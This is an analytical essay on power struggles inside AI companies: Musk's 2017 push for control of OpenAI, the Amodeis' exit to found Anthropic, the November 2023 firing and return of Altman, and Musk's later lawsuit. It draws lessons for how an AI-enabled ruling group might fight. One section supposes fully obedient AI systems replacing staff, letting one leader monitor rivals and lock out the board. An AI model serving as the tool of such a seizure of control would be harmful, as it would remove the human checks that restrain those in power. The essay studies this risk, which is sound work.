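Leadership fights inside AI companies, most of them at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, are the closest thing so far to a ruling group's struggle over who directs the most advanced AI systems. People who lost these fights raised money from investors and rented chips from other companies, whereas an exiled co-ruler might struggle to find a foreign host with chips to spare.

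### Who would control OpenAI

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit. Musk gave it about $38 million, far less than the $1 billion he had pledged, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). By 2017 the founders thought building AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing, and began to negotiate over a for-profit company that could raise the money. OpenAI (2024) released many of their emails to answer a lawsuit by Musk, so one side chose which ones to publish.

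Musk wanted to be chief executive, to own 50 to 60 percent of the shares and to appoint four directors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have had one seat each. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". Once the board grew to sixteen members, his four directors would hold only a quarter of the votes.

But his own terms gave him a way to prevent this. New directors could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, any two could block an appointment, so Musk's four could have kept their majority for as long as they liked. He may have fully intended to give it up, but the others would have had to rely on his word. Altman later testified that Musk refused to sign a contract to give up control. Altman also said that when the founders asked who would have control after Musk's death, Musk suggested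 he might pass it to his children.

On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had worried that Demis Hassabis, who ran the rival laboratory DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman shared that worry, and saw no sense in building a company in which Musk could create one. They also did not understand why Altman cared so much about being chief executive, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation.

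Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they nearly accepted Musk's terms because their shares seemed valuable enough that they didn't worry about control. This is slight evidence that enough wealth can persuade people to give up power, though in this case the effect did not last.

They also rejected Musk's claim that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They argued that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter much more than any individual. Others make the same argument about soldiers and officials.

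Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to staying. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure" against Google, and he proposed merging it into his car company, Tesla. The others refused, and he left in February.

Musk gave a different account, testifying that his control would have been temporary and that it made sense for the person supplying almost all the money to have it at first, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders*. His side could also point to Brockman's private journal from 2017, in which he wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's journal seemingly outlines plot with Altman to oust Musk*. OpenAI replied that Musk had taken the journal out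 of context. Both sides agree that Musk asked for initial control, so they disagree mainly about motives. Brockman could have both feared a future dictator and wanted to escape a difficult partner.

Neither side could dismiss the other, because Musk could withdraw his money and the others could refuse to work under him. His money proved easier to replace than their skills, as Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, 2021 and 2023.

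### The founders of Anthropic leave

Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela left senior jobs at OpenAI in 2020 (Drew, *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*). They founded Anthropic with several former colleagues the following year.

In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said that Dario Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and that Altman would neither accept nor reject these conditions. Sutskever thought the conditions were unfair but conceded that he did not know them precisely. Amodei has said in interviews that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and that he preferred to pursue his own with people he trusted.

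Amodei had no way to remove Altman or Brockman, though Altman could have dismissed him. When Amodei left OpenAI, he took colleagues and a knowledge of how to train large models, which they shared, but no weights or chips. Within six years, by October 2026, the best model from Anthropic, the company he co-founded, was level with OpenAI's. An expelled general could very rarely build an army equal to the ruler's in that time.

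### Five days in November 2023

By 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI. A majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and neither investors nor staff could dismiss the directors. Sutskever, a director and the chief scientist, had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He said in his deposition that it had not seemed feasible until several directors had left and Altman's friends no longer had an obvious majority.

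In autumn 2023 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, sent a 52-page memo to the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, accusing Sam Altman, the chief executive, of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it in a self-deleting email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Many of his examples came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he did not check them with several of the other people involved.

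On Friday 17 November the four directors fired Altman and removed Brockman from the board, and Brockman then quit. They had kept the plan secret even from Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. But they had not won over the people whose cooperation they would need afterwards, the same mistake Kim Jae-gyu had made with South Korea's army. Sutskever said he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

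Those involved still disagree about why Altman was fired. Former directors testified that he had been dishonest with the board and resisted its oversight. At the time, Fortune (2023) repeated anonymous claims that he and Sutskever had clashed over how fast to turn AI into products. Asked in court whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman said, "I believe so." Nadella said he never got a clear explanation from the directors and mentioned possible jealousies. A law firm that investigated for the next board concluded in 2024 that the directors had acted within their powers but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

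Over the weekend the directors discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI, the company they had left after losing the fight of 2020. Sutskever opposed it and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

On Monday Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman. Meanwhile, OpenAI's employees were signing a letter in which they threatened to follow the two men unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reported more than 500 signatures from a staff of about 770. By the end of the day 747 employees had signed, or 97 percent of the staff, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever also signed and said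 he regretted his part in the firing. Altman was back in charge five days after losing his job, and three of the four directors who had fired him left the board.

### What brought Altman back

Without Altman and Brockman, the board had four members, and Sutskever's change of mind left him outnumbered three to one. The other three could legally have stayed and kept Altman out, so the board's votes cannot explain his return. Their failure fits Svolik's finding about ruling councils with no force behind them, although the force in this case was a threat to stop work.

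That threat was less firm than the number of signatures suggests. The employees wrote only that they "may choose to resign", and some probably signed because nearly everyone else had. Even if only half the signers had left, though, OpenAI would have lost almost half its staff. Signing also became safer as the list grew, so someone who would never have quit alone took little risk by adding a name to 500 others, much like Singh's officers.

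Microsoft made leaving even safer by promising every employee a job. Within 24 hours of the firing, it had completed the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire them, according to Nadella's testimony in The American Bazaar. Yet most employees had a strong reason to prefer staying at OpenAI with Altman. Fortune (2023) reported that they had been about to sell some of their shares at an $86 billion company valuation, and that the sale would almost certainly not happen unless he returned. Investors were also pressing for his return, and Microsoft signalled that it would not object, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. The job offer was therefore most useful to employees as a threat, and they never had to carry it out.

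The staff would probably have had much of this power even without Microsoft. Nadella said he had tried to hire Altman and Brockman partly to stop them from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, so other employers were available. Without the staff, Microsoft would have gained two executives and put little pressure on the board.

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff changed what a walkout would mean. Sutskever recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, Toner answered that its destruction would be consistent with its mission. A director who believed that had little reason to give in to a threat to wreck the company. But if the staff moved to Microsoft, they would continue the same work where the board had no say. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing and had rights to use its technology. The directors could have kept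 the model weights and full legal authority while Microsoft had the chips and nearly everyone who knew how to use them.

The staff probably decided the outcome, though Microsoft made their threat to quit much harder to resist. We can't know how the week would have gone without Microsoft's job offer, the share sale or the investors. The directors also weakened their own position by explaining so little. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. A board that had prepared the staff and named a respected successor might have won.

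### If AI had done the staff's work

If AI systems had done the work of all 770 employees and obeyed the board, there would have been no letter and no workforce for Microsoft to hire away. Altman's dismissal would probably have stood unless Microsoft had been willing to cut off OpenAI's computing power. If the systems had instead obeyed Altman as chief executive, he might have learned of Sutskever's memo early and locked the directors out before they could vote.

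The November 2023 fight is weak evidence that rivals within an automated ruling group could restrain one another, because its outcome depended largely on the need for human labour, which full automation would remove. But Microsoft's control of the chips would have survived automation and might have become the most important check on whoever won.

Partial automation could give a few employees more power before it took power away from the rest. If a laboratory needed only twenty people to run its systems, those twenty could paralyse it more easily than 747 people could, because a smaller group would agree more easily. But a board could also buy their loyalty more easily.

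Sutskever and Brockman predicted in 2017 that the ability to leave would lose its value as the company approached AGI. It was still very valuable six years later, when OpenAI needed hundreds of skilled people to build its models. The prediction could still hold, because it was about a company much closer to not needing them.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk founded xAI in 2023 and sued OpenAI the next year. He argued that Altman and Brockman had deceived him about turning a charity into a profit-making business. OpenAI replied that he was trying to damage a competitor. Ruwitch (2026) reports that Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and that he asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company. In 2025 he had made an unsolicited $97 billion offer for control of OpenAI.

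On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury found, after about two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jurors decided only the questions about timing, not whether Altman and Brockman had wronged him (The Decoder, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

In June another federal judge dismissed a separate case in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. She ruled that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026).

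Musk's main case shows that these fights work differently when an outside authority exists. A judge could have removed the leaders of one of the world's most powerful AI companies, and both sides spent weeks arguing before her rather than trying to seize the company's computers.

### What the losers kept

The losers in all four fights kept their freedom and either money or the means to compete:

| Fight | At stake | Who could remove whom | What decided it | What the losers kept |
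|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk and the other founders, 2017–18 | Control of a planned for-profit company | Neither side could dismiss the other | The others refused his terms and later found another backer | Musk kept his other companies and later founded xAI |
| The Amodeis' departure, 2020 | By Sutskever's account, control of research | Altman could dismiss them, but they could not dismiss him | They left | Their expertise and some colleagues, with whom they founded Anthropic |
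| The board and Altman, 2023 | Who would run OpenAI | The board could dismiss Altman, and nobody could dismiss the board | The staff's threat to leave, backed by Microsoft's offer | D'Angelo kept his seat; Sutskever kept his shares and later founded a company |
| Musk's lawsuit, 2024–26 | Up to $150 billion and OpenAI's leadership | A court could have removed Altman and Brockman | A legal time limit | Musk kept xAI and could appeal |

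These leadership fights do not look winner-take-all. Sutskever said in his deposition that his stake in OpenAI had become more valuable since he left in 2024, so he profited from the success of Altman, whom he had tried to remove. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that Musk's xAI has merged with his rocket company, SpaceX.

The newer companies have lost founders as well. Sutskever became chief executive of his company, Safe Superintelligence, in 2025 after his co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta. Thinking Machines, which Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, parted ways with its co-founder and chief technology officer, Barret Zoph, in January 2026. He promptly returned to OpenAI with two colleagues. By February 2026 half of xAI's twelve founders had left. Not all of these departures were fights for control, and the companies have published little about the reasons. But the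 departures show how easily senior people can move between rivals.

These few cases are a poor sample. Three of the four main fights were over control of OpenAI, and most of the evidence about them comes from people with money or reputations at stake. Fights are also more likely to become public where control is divided. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so directors could not remove him the way OpenAI's board removed Altman. A list of boardroom fights leaves out leaders whom nobody can challenge.

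The losers also did well for reasons that might not apply to a ruling group. They had lost a fight over a company, and the winners had little power over them outside it. Courts protected their shares, and California law generally prevents employers from barring former staff from joining or founding a competitor. Investors were eager to fund them, and they could rent chips from companies that the winners did not control. A ruler who controlled the courts, the money and the data centres could deny a defeated colleague all of this.

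The 2017 quarrel is more relevant to rulers than the comfortable exits that followed. The founders said they wanted to prevent one person from controlling AGI, but they still fought over control of the company because none of them could be sure that a partner would give up power later. They fought when AGI was a distant prospect, as one would expect from Powell's theory of early fights over a shift in power.

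Such quarrels probably stayed mild because people were free to leave. Dario Amodei did not have to defeat Altman and Brockman to pursue his own plans, because he could start another company. A co-ruler with nowhere else to go would have to submit or try to win.
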